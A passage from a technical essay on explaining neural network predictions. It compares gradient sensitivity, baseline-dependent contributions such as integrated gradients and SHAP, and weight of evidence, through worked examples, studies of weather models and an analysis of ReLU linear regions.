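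According to Ancona and colleagues, local attributions are suited to finding small changes that produce a desired change in the output, such as the tiny perturbations that make a network misclassify an image. They think people usually want global attributions from an explanation. They also write that the two tasks "only converge when the model is linear". This could mislead readers, because their investment model is linear, but its slopes and contributions rank the two investments in opposite orders.

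### Three exact senses of evidence

"Evidence for a prediction" can mean a feature's contribution to the score or how much the score changes when we delete or replace the feature. Ancona and colleagues include a simple version of the second in their comparison, setting one feature at a time to zero. They show that the resulting change in score equals the feature's value multiplied by the score's average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. With integrated gradients, all features move together.

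Statistics offers another definition, the weight of evidence. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good developed it over several decades. Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, calls the topic "almost as important as that of probability itself". For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the definition is

W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

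The weight is positive if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the weight is also the amount the evidence adds to the log odds of the hypothesis. Good derived the measure from a few requirements, one of which is that the weights of successive pieces of evidence add together. According to *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), it is the only function that meets these requirements, up to a constant factor.

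*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who knows that fever is twice as common in patients with flu as in other patients. A fever then doubles the odds of flu, whatever they were before, so its weight of evidence is log 2, or about 0.69.

With a second symptom, the example becomes a small additive model in which all three senses of evidence can be compared. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have flu. Fever occurs in 80 per cent of these patients and 40 per cent of the others, and cough in 90 and 30 per cent. Suppose also that the two symptoms are independent within each group. If we code a symptom as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the log odds of flu are

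S = −5.24 + 1.79 × fever + 3.04 × cough

Consider a patient with a fever but no cough. The score is −3.45, which corresponds to a 3 per cent probability of flu.

| Measure | Fever (present) | Cough (absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.79 | 3.04 |
| Contribution, measured from no symptoms | 1.79 | 0 |
| Effect of removal, by setting the symptom to 0 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Weight of evidence | 0.69 | −1.95 |

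The contribution and the effect of removal agree, as they do in any additive model that uses the same values for the baseline and the replacement. The weight of evidence differs from both. Having no cough is seven times as common among patients without flu as among patients with it, so it is strong evidence against flu. But it contributes nothing when the baseline is a patient without symptoms, because the baseline patient has no cough either. The fever's contribution is larger than its weight of evidence because the contribution compares having a fever with having none, and having no fever would have been evidence against flu.

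The slope is steepest for cough, a symptom the patient does not have. This slope correctly shows that developing a cough would change the diagnosis more than losing the fever would. However, its positive sign does not show that the absence of a cough is the main evidence against flu in this patient.

The effect of removing a symptom also matches the weight of evidence if "removing" it means that the doctor does not know about it. Given only the fever, the log odds are −1.50. Learning that there is no cough lowers them to −3.45, a drop of 1.95, which is exactly the weight. Setting a symptom to 0, by contrast, means that the patient does not have it.

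When features interact, a feature's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. If the score is x₁x₂, each input contributes ½ at (1, 1) relative to a baseline of (0, 0), but setting either one to zero removes the entire score, so the two effects add up to 2. If the score is instead the larger of x₁ and x₂, setting just one of them to zero changes nothing, although together they produce the whole score. One number per feature is too little to describe interactions, and Ancona and colleagues prove that no method in their comparison gives contributions that correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features, unless the model behaves linearly.

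Ancona and colleagues also found this difference in a network that classifies handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high importance scores to the empty space in the middle, while removing pixels one at a time did not. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, the one-at-a-time ranking changed the network's score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that each pixel in the middle matters little alone but that several matter together.

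### Whose evidence: the network's or the world's

A feature's weight of evidence depends on how often the feature occurs in each class, whereas its contribution and removal effect depend on what the network computes. If a network ignores coughs, a cough has no contribution and no removal effect, however strongly it indicates flu in real patients. Someone auditing the network needs to know that it ignores coughs, which a correct weight of evidence would not reveal.

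We can instead calculate the weight from a model's own probabilities, but most classifiers estimate the probability of a class given the input, not the probability of the input given the class. Even a model that estimates the second probability may get it wrong. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns that the log ratio may then not represent the evidence in the data.

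These difficulties may partly explain why work on explaining models rarely uses the measure. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, who knew of no earlier investigation of it for this purpose, built a method that rules out classes step by step and gives weights for groups of features. If the features depend on each other, each weight must account for the features before it, so the weights can change with the order of the features. Most of the ten practitioners they interviewed used the tool successfully, although some struggled with ideas such as the prior probability of a class.

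Five years later, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, still count only a few such works. They apply the measure to a different hypothesis, that a certain set of features is relevant to a prediction. Their evidence is how often an explanation method selects that set when run repeatedly on the same input.

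### A regression with known contributions

With real data, nobody knows the correct contributions, so Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from a formula:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

They trained a network on 2,000 examples and computed explanations for 1,000 new ones.

| Feature | Values | True contribution, measured from zero | Gradient in the trained network |
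|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | bell curve around 0 | X₁ | close to 1 |
| X₂ | bell curve around 2 | X₂ | close to 1 |
| X₃ | evenly spread from −1 to 2 | X₃² | spread almost evenly |
| X₄ | 1 in 40% of cases, otherwise 0 | X₄ | close to 1 |

The gradients match the formula's slopes, which are 1 for each linear term and 2X₃ for the squared term. The values of 2X₃ are evenly spread because those of X₃ are. But a case with X₁ = 0.1 has the same gradient for X₁ as a case with X₁ = 2, although X₁ contributes twenty times as much in the second case. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the distributions that Koenen and Wright expected for contributions measured from zero.

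In larger simulations, they checked how closely each method's values followed the true contributions from case to case. For continuous features, the correlations for gradients varied widely around zero. This was bound to happen with linear effects, because the true slope is constant and any variation in the measured gradient comes from imperfections in the trained network. The result confirms that gradients are not contributions, but it does not show that they are bad at measuring sensitivity.

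Another of their tests favoured gradients. Only ten of the 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright checked whether each method ranked those ten highest in each case. The plain gradient was almost perfect for linear effects and categorical features. Contribution methods with the average input as their single baseline did much worse, because a feature that matters to the model contributes almost nothing when its value is close to average. Apart from the gradient methods, SHAP-type methods with many baselines were the most reliable, and they beat gradients on nonlinear effects when training data was plentiful. The simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so real data could be harder for all of these methods.

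### The reply that every contribution depends on a baseline

Researchers now classify explanation methods partly by whether they explain a change in the score or the score itself. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy lists the properties that each method satisfies. Saliency maps lack completeness, and they can assign zero to a feature that changes the prediction. Sarpong and Commey do not treat disagreement between a saliency map and a SHAP explanation as a sign that either is faulty, because the two methods compute different quantities.

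But they also conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", which defenders of the gradient can use as an argument against contributions. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients divides the score of x₁x₂ equally between x₁ and x₂. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns the whole score to x₂, although the model, the input and the prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey cite work on real models in which an all-zero baseline and an average baseline gave most features opposite signs.

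A black baseline gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, even the pixels that make up a black cat. Missing ink also gets zero, as in the twos and eights of Baehrens and colleagues. Yet in their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues count the missing stroke on the left of a "3" as strong evidence for that digit.

Relevance propagation does not require a baseline input, but it still requires a neutral score. The 2017 paper by Samek and colleagues describes that score as the state of maximum uncertainty. This is correct if the score is the log odds between two classes, because zero then means even odds. It is less clear for a network with one score per class, where a score of zero has no fixed meaning because adding 5 to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

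Sarpong and Commey reply that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour as long as researchers state which one they used, since different baselines correspond to different questions. In Koenen and Wright's regression, for example, X₂ contributes 2 on average when measured from zero but 0 when measured from its own mean, because the comparison is then with a typical case. Research on how people explain things also gives this view some support. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues review work suggesting that people tend to explain why one thing happened rather than another, and a baseline likewise makes the comparison explicit.

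This answer is convincing, but it makes a pixel's contribution depend on the choice of baseline, and a careless or self-serving choice can make an important feature look irrelevant. The gradient needs no baseline only because it does not compare the score with anything, so it still does not explain the score.

Some methods depend less on any single baseline because they average over many examples from the data. Koenen and Wright found that such methods tended to be the most accurate for weak and moderate effects. But the user still has to choose the examples. If a bank explains a rejected loan application by comparing it with all applications, a low income may contribute little because many applicants have one. If the bank compares it only with approved applications, the same income could contribute the most.

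## The case that sensitivity is the right thing to measure

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would get the application approved. An engineer testing a camera system may want to know whether a little noise could change its decision. Both are asking what the model would do with a different input. For small changes, the gradient gives an approximate answer, which anyone can check by changing the input slightly and running the model again. A correct account of how much each feature contributed to the score can still leave unclear whether increasing a feature would raise or lower it.

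### Two models with the same contribution

Consider two models with a single input x. Model A is simply A(x) = x. Model B rises three times as steeply at first and then turns down:

B(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and B(x) = 2 − x beyond it

Both models give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, every complete method must assign x a contribution of 1 in both models, because x is the only input. But the slope at x = 1 is 1 in A and −1 in B, so a slight increase in x raises A's score and lowers B's.

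*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is general. It treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test, in which the reader uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "a slight increase in this feature raises the score" and "a slight increase lowers it". A rule for deciding has one probability of being right when the score rises and another when it falls. For guessing, these two probabilities add to 1. Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "rises" 70 per cent of the time is right with probability 0.7 when the score rises and 0.3 when it falls. An explanation helps with the task only if it allows a total above 1.

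The contributions in A and B do not allow this. A reader who sees a contribution of 1 has to treat both models alike. If the reader answers "rises" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q for A and 1 − q for B, and these two probabilities sum to 1 for any q.

### What the theorem assumes and what it proves

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. If we add the same terms in other features to A and B, both methods still give x a contribution of 1 in each model, so the example extends to models with many inputs.

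The class of possible models also has to be rich enough. If the reader knew that the model was linear, they could infer a slope of 1 from a contribution of 1 over a distance of 1. Neural networks can bend between the baseline and the input, so they easily meet this requirement. The distance to the baseline matters too. With a baseline of 0.9, x would contribute 0.1 in A and −0.1 in B, and the signs would show the direction.

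Under the theorem's conditions, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a total above 1. This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that contributions mislead in every network. In one setting, Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete, and they prove that the gradient succeeds at the task when the changes are small enough.

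The gradient would fail just as badly at a test about contributions. Suppose a model C starts at C(0) = 0, falls with a slope of −3 until x = 0.5, and then rises with a slope of 1, so that C(1) = −1. At x = 1 it has the same slope as A, but x contributes −1 to C's score and 1 to A's. The theorem shows that contributions are unreliable for questions about nearby inputs, but not that they fail to measure what they are meant to measure.

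### Eight datasets and the advice to query the model

To find out whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on neural networks for eight datasets. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show how often a rule correctly detects an effect against how often it reports one that isn't there. Random guessing produces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and the curves for SHAP and integrated gradients often stayed close to it. The paper doesn't give the areas under the curves, so the overall differences between methods are hard to judge.

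They advise defining the task concretely and then querying the model directly, by running it on many altered inputs and recording the outputs. They estimate that this takes about 20,000 queries for a model with 10 features. That is feasible for a typical loan model, but covering the possible changes to a picture with 30,000 numbers is infeasible.

This advice weakens the case for the gradient as well as the case for contributions. Someone who already has a particular change in mind can run the model once more to get its exact effect, while the gradient gives only an estimate. The gradient is most useful when there are too many possible changes to try, because one backward pass estimates the effects of all the small ones.

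### Which change would alter the decision

Recourse is a change that a person could make to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) defines it formally. The person can change their input by at most a distance δ. There may be further limits, since few people can double their income quickly and age can only go up. A change is satisfactory if it improves the outcome by at least τ. An attribution method provides recourse if its vector points towards a satisfactory change for every input where one exists.

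One of their examples shows how contributions can fail. The model is f(x) = e^(−x²), a bell curve that peaks at zero, and the user wants to lower the score. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns x a contribution of f(x) − 1, which is −0.98 at both x = 2 and x = −2. Unless the user can jump across the peak, they need to move right from 2 and left from −2, but the contributions are identical. The slope distinguishes the two cases, since it is −0.07 at x = 2 and 0.07 at x = −2.

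The gradient can also fail to show how to raise a score, as it did for Baehrens and colleagues at the centre of a cluster. If f(x) = x², moving either way from x = 0 raises the score, but the slope there is zero. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby points, still gives zero.

For functions like this one, no attribution method can provide recourse everywhere and also vary continuously with the input. Suppose the user can move by 1 and needs the score to rise by 0.5. Moving right is enough from any x of at least −0.25, and moving left is enough from any x of at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would work. Fokkema and colleagues prove that such functions exist for a wide range of user goals.

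The failure of integrated gradients is more serious, however. The gradient fails at a single point on x², whereas on the bell curve, anyone who reads the sign of the integrated gradients as a direction will go the wrong way from every x greater than δ.

Fokkema and colleagues also give the example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The score is the squared difference between their average pixel values. For one rejected picture, the gradient correctly showed that a darker background would help. A darker background would also have helped another picture, but there the gradient was zero at every pixel, and SHAP did no better. The slope of a squared difference is proportional to the difference, so the gradient is zero when the person and the background have the same average brightness.

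### Looking for spurious features

A spurious feature is one that correlates with a class in the training data but should not affect the decision, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also frame the search for such features as a hypothesis test of whether the model's output changes when the feature varies.

A feature can have a contribution of zero even though small changes to it affect the score. Suppose the score rises linearly from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 as the feature reaches 1. At 1, the feature contributes nothing relative to a baseline of 0, but the slope is −2. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists a common misreading of attributions in which people assume that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant, or even that a classifier is fair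 because a protected characteristic such as gender has zero attribution.

A gradient of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature, because the score may have levelled off. The gradient is a reasonable check for something that varies by small amounts, such as the overall brightness of a scan. But a hospital's mark on an X-ray is either there or not, so the best test is to run the model on the same X-ray with and without the mark.

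### Three points in one linear region

The ranking of features by contribution can also change while the model's response to small changes stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) show this in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* with a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. They compare three points where both inputs are above 1, using (0, 0) as the baseline.

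| Point | Score | Slopes | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 16 | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |

The path from the baseline to each point explains these numbers. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 3. After that, x₁ gets 3 for each further unit and x₂ gets 1. The point (4, 4) is three units further on, so x₁ gets 1 + 9 = 10 and x₂ gets 3 + 3 = 6. The point (1.5, 1.5) is only half a unit further on, so x₁ gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and x₂ still gets more, at 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.

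Srinivas and Fleuret call the results for the two lower points counter-intuitive, because the score is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points. They then prove that no saliency map can in general be both complete and constant within a linear region. In their version of the example, the score also drops to zero when only one input is above 1. A ReLU network cannot compute such a jump exactly, but the example doesn't need it. If each input instead changes its own slope at 1, the function is continuous and all the numbers in the table stay the same.

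Contributions can mislead someone choosing which input to adjust. In the example, someone at (1.5, 1.5) who can raise one input slightly should raise x₁, although x₂ has the larger contribution. As with the two investments, both rankings are correct, because x₂ did account for 3.5 of the 6 points gained from the baseline.

### Adjoint sensitivity in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used input gradients for decades, under the name "adjoint sensitivity". The Glossary of Meteorology entry *Adjoint sensitivity* defines it as the gradient of a single number that summarises a forecast, with respect to the model's starting conditions and other inputs. That number might be the kinetic energy of the wind over a region two days ahead. An adjoint model computes the gradient by working backwards through the forecast, as backpropagation does in a neural network.

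According to slides from NASA, rerunning a forecast with one starting condition changed gives the exact effect of that change on every aspect of the forecast. A single adjoint run covers every possible change, but it gives only a linear estimate of their effects on one aspect. Forecasters use these estimates to trace the sources of forecast errors and decide where extra observations would help most.

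Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, argues that estimating how much a forecast would change makes it easier to explain why, because researchers can then concentrate on the changes that matter. *Adjoint diagnostics for the atmosphere and ocean* mentions a workshop held every two years since 1992 solely on the uses of adjoint models, and calls the sensitivity calculation "a powerful tool" but advises care in interpreting the results. *MITgcm-AD v2* (2024), on a modelling system for the oceans and atmosphere, recommends checking adjoint sensitivities against runs of the full model, since the adjoint assumes that effects are linear.

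*Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks* (2026) describes a neural network that replaces one component of China's global forecast model. The developers also built the network's adjoint, because the system that fits the model's starting conditions to observations needs it.

Physical adjoints also provide an independent standard for judging what a network has learned, which image classification lacks. Higgs and colleagues review several comparisons against this standard. In 2025, Baño-Medina and colleagues found that the gradients of an AI weather model and the adjoint of a physical model both traced the strengthening of the storm Xynthia to the same narrow band of moisture. In 2026, Tian and colleagues found much less agreement for GraphCast, another AI weather model. Its gradients were numerically exact, but they overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor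 of about ten and lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts.

In both cases, the gradients correctly described the networks. GraphCast's gradients exposed a flaw in what the network had learned about the atmosphere. This is a strong argument for measuring sensitivity, because a model with the wrong sensitivities can forecast familiar conditions well and still respond badly to unfamiliar ones.

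### Checking explanations against the Lorenz equations

The comparison is cleanest when the true equations are known, as they are in the 2026 study of the Lorenz-63 system by Higgs and colleagues. Three equations govern the system:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state moves around a butterfly-shaped figure with two lobes. In the corridor between the lobes, a tiny difference in the state can determine which lobe it enters next. Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. Its predictions explain 99.99 per cent of the variance in the test data.

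Because they knew the equations, they could calculate how sensitive the true future state is to each variable without using the network, and they used this as the reference for the gradient. They then put the true sensitivities into the same formulas to build references for two kinds of contribution. For one, they multiplied the sensitivities by the state, and for the other, they averaged them along a path from a baseline. Each kind of explanation agreed best with its own reference.

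| Agreement with a physical reference | Matching reference | Other references |
|---|---|---|
| Share of effects with the correct sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation between sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The sizes leave out one variant of relevance propagation, which passes on only positive contributions and agreed less well. The study shows that sensitivity is easier to verify. Scientists already used the reference for the gradient, whereas Higgs and colleagues had to invent the references for contributions, and one of those still required a choice of baseline. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things, so the study does not show that sensitivity is the better thing to measure.

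Six of the seven explanation methods agreed better with their matching references where the true system stretches small differences mainly in one direction, as it does in the corridor. Most surprisingly, forecast errors were slightly larger in these same places. On the lobes, the network forecast well but its sensitivities were less accurate. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well.

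Part of the pattern may come from their measure of agreement, which compares the directions of two sets of sensitivities and tends to be higher when one large effect dominates both. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer correct sensitivities from accurate forecasts. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) examines the same issue in larger models by comparing their gradients with physical adjoints.

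### Large changes and requests for reasons

Critics reply that people often care about changes too large for the gradient to estimate accurately. In model B, the slope at x = 1 is −1, so the first-order estimate is that lowering x to 0 raises the score from 1 to 2, but the score actually falls to 0. Meteorologists check for this by rerunning the full model with the changes that the adjoint identifies, and users of neural networks can do the same. But this only tests the changes that the gradient identifies, and it may miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, because the slope there is near zero.

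Another reply is that asking why a model made a prediction is different from asking how to change it. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant because the bank's records wrongly show five missed payments, and the model's penalty levels off after two. Removing one missed payment would make almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero. But the applicant needs to know that the missed payments led to the rejection to get the records corrected. Measuring their contribution relative to a clean record would show this.

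Bordt and colleagues are sceptical of such requests for reasons based on human explanations. They describe the main alternative to their position as the idea that a model should explain itself as a person would, by stating the factors relevant to its decision. They consider the similarity to human explanations superficial and prefer to treat explanations as statistics, which are useful only if it is clear what question each one answers.

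The applicant's request does not depend on treating the model like a person, though. The applicant is in effect asking what the score would have been with a clean record, which is also a question about a different input. Defenders of sensitivity are right that such questions matter, but that alone does not favour the gradient, because the change in input may be large.

### Choosing by the change that matters

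Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the choice of change explicit. The user first specifies the changes I that matter, which can be a single change or a random selection. Yeh and colleagues then score an explanation Φ by how badly it predicts their effects:

infidelity = average of [I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The best explanation depends on which changes we make to the input. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient. For a single change from the input to a baseline, any explanation that minimises the infidelity gives a complete set of contributions when multiplied by the change. Setting one feature at a time to zero leads to the effect of removing each feature, and choosing groups of features at random in a particular way leads to the Shapley value.

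In Model B, the best value moves from the slope to the contribution as the change grows. The input is again x = 1, where the score is 1.

| Reduction in x | New score | Best value of Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two differing explanations is correct. But once a user has named the changes that matter, the user can test which explanation better predicts their effects, and so choose between the views for a given task. If the changes are small and numerous, as with sensor noise, the gradient is the natural choice, and a few extra runs of the model will show whether the changes are small enough for it to be accurate. If the user wants to compare the input with one specific alternative, such as a clean credit record, running the model on that alternative gives the total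 effect, which can then be divided into contributions from each feature.

A single explanation cannot always serve several purposes. If a user of model B cares equally about reductions of 0.5 and 1, the value of Φ with the lowest infidelity is 0.6. With that value, the smaller reduction should lower the score by 0.3, but it actually raises the score by 0.5.

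## What the gradient says exactly in a ReLU network

For most functions, the gradient gives only an estimate of how a change to the input will affect the output. In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact for any change that stays within a region around the input. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. How useful this exactness is depends on the size of the region and on a constant that the gradient leaves out.

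### On and off units

Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to the sum. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and passes it along unchanged. If the sum is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so the class score has the form

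f(x) = w · x + b

where w · x is the sum of every input value times its own slope. The slopes w are the input gradient, and the constant b is the intercept.

In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) call the set of inputs that share one on/off pattern a "linear region". Every unit adds one linear condition on the input, so a region is convex with flat sides. If an image and an altered version of it have the same pattern, the formula therefore holds at every point on the straight line between them. One can check whether the patterns match by running the network on both images and comparing which units are on.

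Many other common layers are also linear in pieces. Convolutions are linear, and so are skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, adds boundaries wherever a different value becomes the largest. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a layer. During training it depends on the other examples in the batch, but in a finished network it multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, as *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains. The softmax is not linear in pieces, so the formula holds for class scores but not for probabilities.

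### A network with two hidden units

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out completely:

f = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3 ReLU(x₂ − 2)

The hidden units are u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and v = ReLU(x₂ − 2). Each can be active or inactive, so the input space divides into four regions, one for each activation pattern.

| Unit u | Unit v | Score | Gradient | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
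| off | off | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| on | off | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (2, 2) | −2 |
| off | on | −3x₂ + 6 | (0, −3) | 6 |
| on | on | 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 | (2, −1) | 4 |

At the point (2, 1), only u is on. The score is 4, the gradient is (2, 2) and the intercept is −2. At (2, 3), both units are on. The score is 5, the gradient is (2, −1) and the intercept is 4.

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) writes the gradient as a product of the network's weight matrices, after setting the weights into every switched-off unit to zero. Here u has input weights (1, 1) and v has (0, 1), and their output weights are 2 and −3. At (2, 1), v is off and the gradient is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). At (2, 3), both units are on and the gradient is 2 × (1, 1) − 3 × (0, 1) = (2, −1). The biases of −1 and −2 give the intercept in the same way. It is 2 × (−1) = −2 at (2, 1) and 2 × (−1)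 − 3 × (−2) = 4 at (2, 3). In a deeper network, the same calculation proceeds layer by layer, and each layer's biases contribute to the intercept.

The gradient at (2, 3) shows that a small increase in x₂ lowers the score. But setting x₂ to zero also lowers the score, from 5 to 2. As x₂ falls from 3 to 2, the score rises from 5 to 6, as the gradient predicts. At x₂ = 2, unit v switches off, and from there the score falls by 2 each time x₂ decreases by 1. Extrapolating from the gradient at (2, 3) to x₂ = 0 would give a score of 8.

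The sensitivity to x₂ and the effect of removing it therefore have opposite signs, even though the gradient is exact. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives a third result.

| Measure at (2, 3) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2 | −1 |
| Drop in score when set to zero | 4 | 3 |
| Contribution by integrated gradients | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Here x₂ has a negative slope because the score falls as x₂ rises above 2. Its contribution is still positive because the score rises with x₂ up to 2.

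### Networks without biases

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient does determine the score. If we multiply the input by a positive number k, every sum in the first layer is also multiplied by k. No sum changes sign, so no unit switches, and the outputs of the layer grow by the same factor. The same happens in each later layer, which gives

f(kx) = k f(x)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to k and set k to 1. The left side becomes ∇f(x) · x and the right side becomes f(x), so

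f(x) = ∇f(x) · x

Without biases, the score is the sum of each input value times its slope. Dropping the biases from the example gives g = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3 ReLU(x₂). At (2, 3), its gradient is (2, −1), and the products 4 and −3 add up to the score of 1.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses this property to compute contributions with one backward pass instead of the usual 20 to 300. Every point on the line from an all-zero baseline to the input is a multiple of the input and so has the same gradient. The average gradient along the line is therefore the gradient at the input, and integrated gradients reduces to the gradient times the input. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases lowers accuracy surprisingly little in two applications.

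Removing the bias terms restricts what a network can compute. An all-zero image gives every class a score of zero. Multiplying all pixel values by the same positive number multiplies all the scores by that number, so it never changes which class has the highest score. That may be welcome if photographs differ only in brightness, but not if brightness distinguishes the classes.

Even without biases, an input's contribution may not equal the effect of removing it. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives a score of 1 at (2, 1), where x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by only 1, because the score cannot fall below zero.

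### What the intercept hides

With biases, the argument still works if we scale them together with the input. Multiplying the input and every bias by k multiplies every sum in the network by k. Differentiating as before gives the identity that Srinivas and Fleuret prove by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1:

f(x) = ∇f(x) · x + (sum over all biases of the bias times the slope of f with respect to it)

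The sum over the biases is the intercept. At (2, 3), slope times value gives 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, which add up to 1, while the score is 5. The remaining 4 is the intercept, made up of −2 from the bias of u and +6 from the bias of v.

The +6 comes from the threshold in unit v. When x₂ exceeds 2, unit v lowers the score by 3 times the excess, so at x₂ = 3 the penalty is 3. Multiplying the slope by the value of x₂ measures the penalty from 0 instead of 2, which gives 9, and the +6 in the intercept makes up the difference. Much of the intercept therefore depends on how the network responds to x₂, even though the formula does not assign it to any input.

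The gradient does not show any of this. The original network and its bias-free version have the same gradient at (2, 3), but one scores 5 and the other scores 1. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bias added directly to the output can change by any amount without affecting the gradient. In a classifier, adding 100 to the cat score could turn every prediction into "cat" while the saliency map for each class score stayed the same. A small change to a hidden unit's bias also leaves the gradient unchanged, as long as no unit switches on or off.

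The intercept can be large. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored average from each value, which has the same effect as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

### One number too few

Srinivas and Fleuret say that no saliency map can in general be both complete and constant within a linear region. The points (2, 3) and (2, 4) illustrate why, taking completeness in its usual sense. They lie in the same region but have scores of 5 and 4. A map that is the same at both points has the same total at both, so it cannot match both scores.

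Their own definition of completeness is looser, requiring only that some formula, the same for all models, recovers the score from the map and the input. The gradient is complete by this standard for networks without biases, because its dot product with the input is the score. Their proposition is that no map can be complete for all piecewise linear functions if, within each region, it depends only on that region's slopes and intercept.

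The proof in their supplement is a counting argument. With D inputs, a region's linear function has D + 1 numbers (D slopes and an intercept), but a saliency map has only D. They conclude that two different functions must share a map. A formula that computes the score from the map and the input would then have to give both functions the same score throughout the region, but two different linear functions cannot agree everywhere in it.

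The last step is correct, but the proposition is strictly false as stated. The count alone does not prove that two functions must share a map, because a single real number can store two others. For example, alternating the digits of 1.23 and 4.56 gives 14.2536, and with suitable rules for signs and endless decimals, this works for any pair. A map could therefore store the intercept and one slope together in its first entry and the remaining slopes in the other entries. It would be fixed within each region, and a formula could unpack it and compute the score.

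Requiring the map to vary continuously with the slopes and the intercept repairs the proof. Packing digits violates this requirement, because all of a number's digits change at once when it rises from just below 1 to 1. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer implies that any continuous map from D + 1 freely varying numbers to D numbers gives the same result for at least two different sets of D + 1 numbers. The rest of the proof then holds. Varying the function around the input while keeping it fixed around the baseline repairs the version with a baseline in the same way.

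Continuity is a mild assumption, because a map that packed the digits of several numbers into one could not be read as a heatmap. Under that assumption, a conventional map cannot fully describe even one linear function. It is short by only one number, so reporting the intercept alongside the gradient describes the score exactly throughout the region.

### Full-gradients

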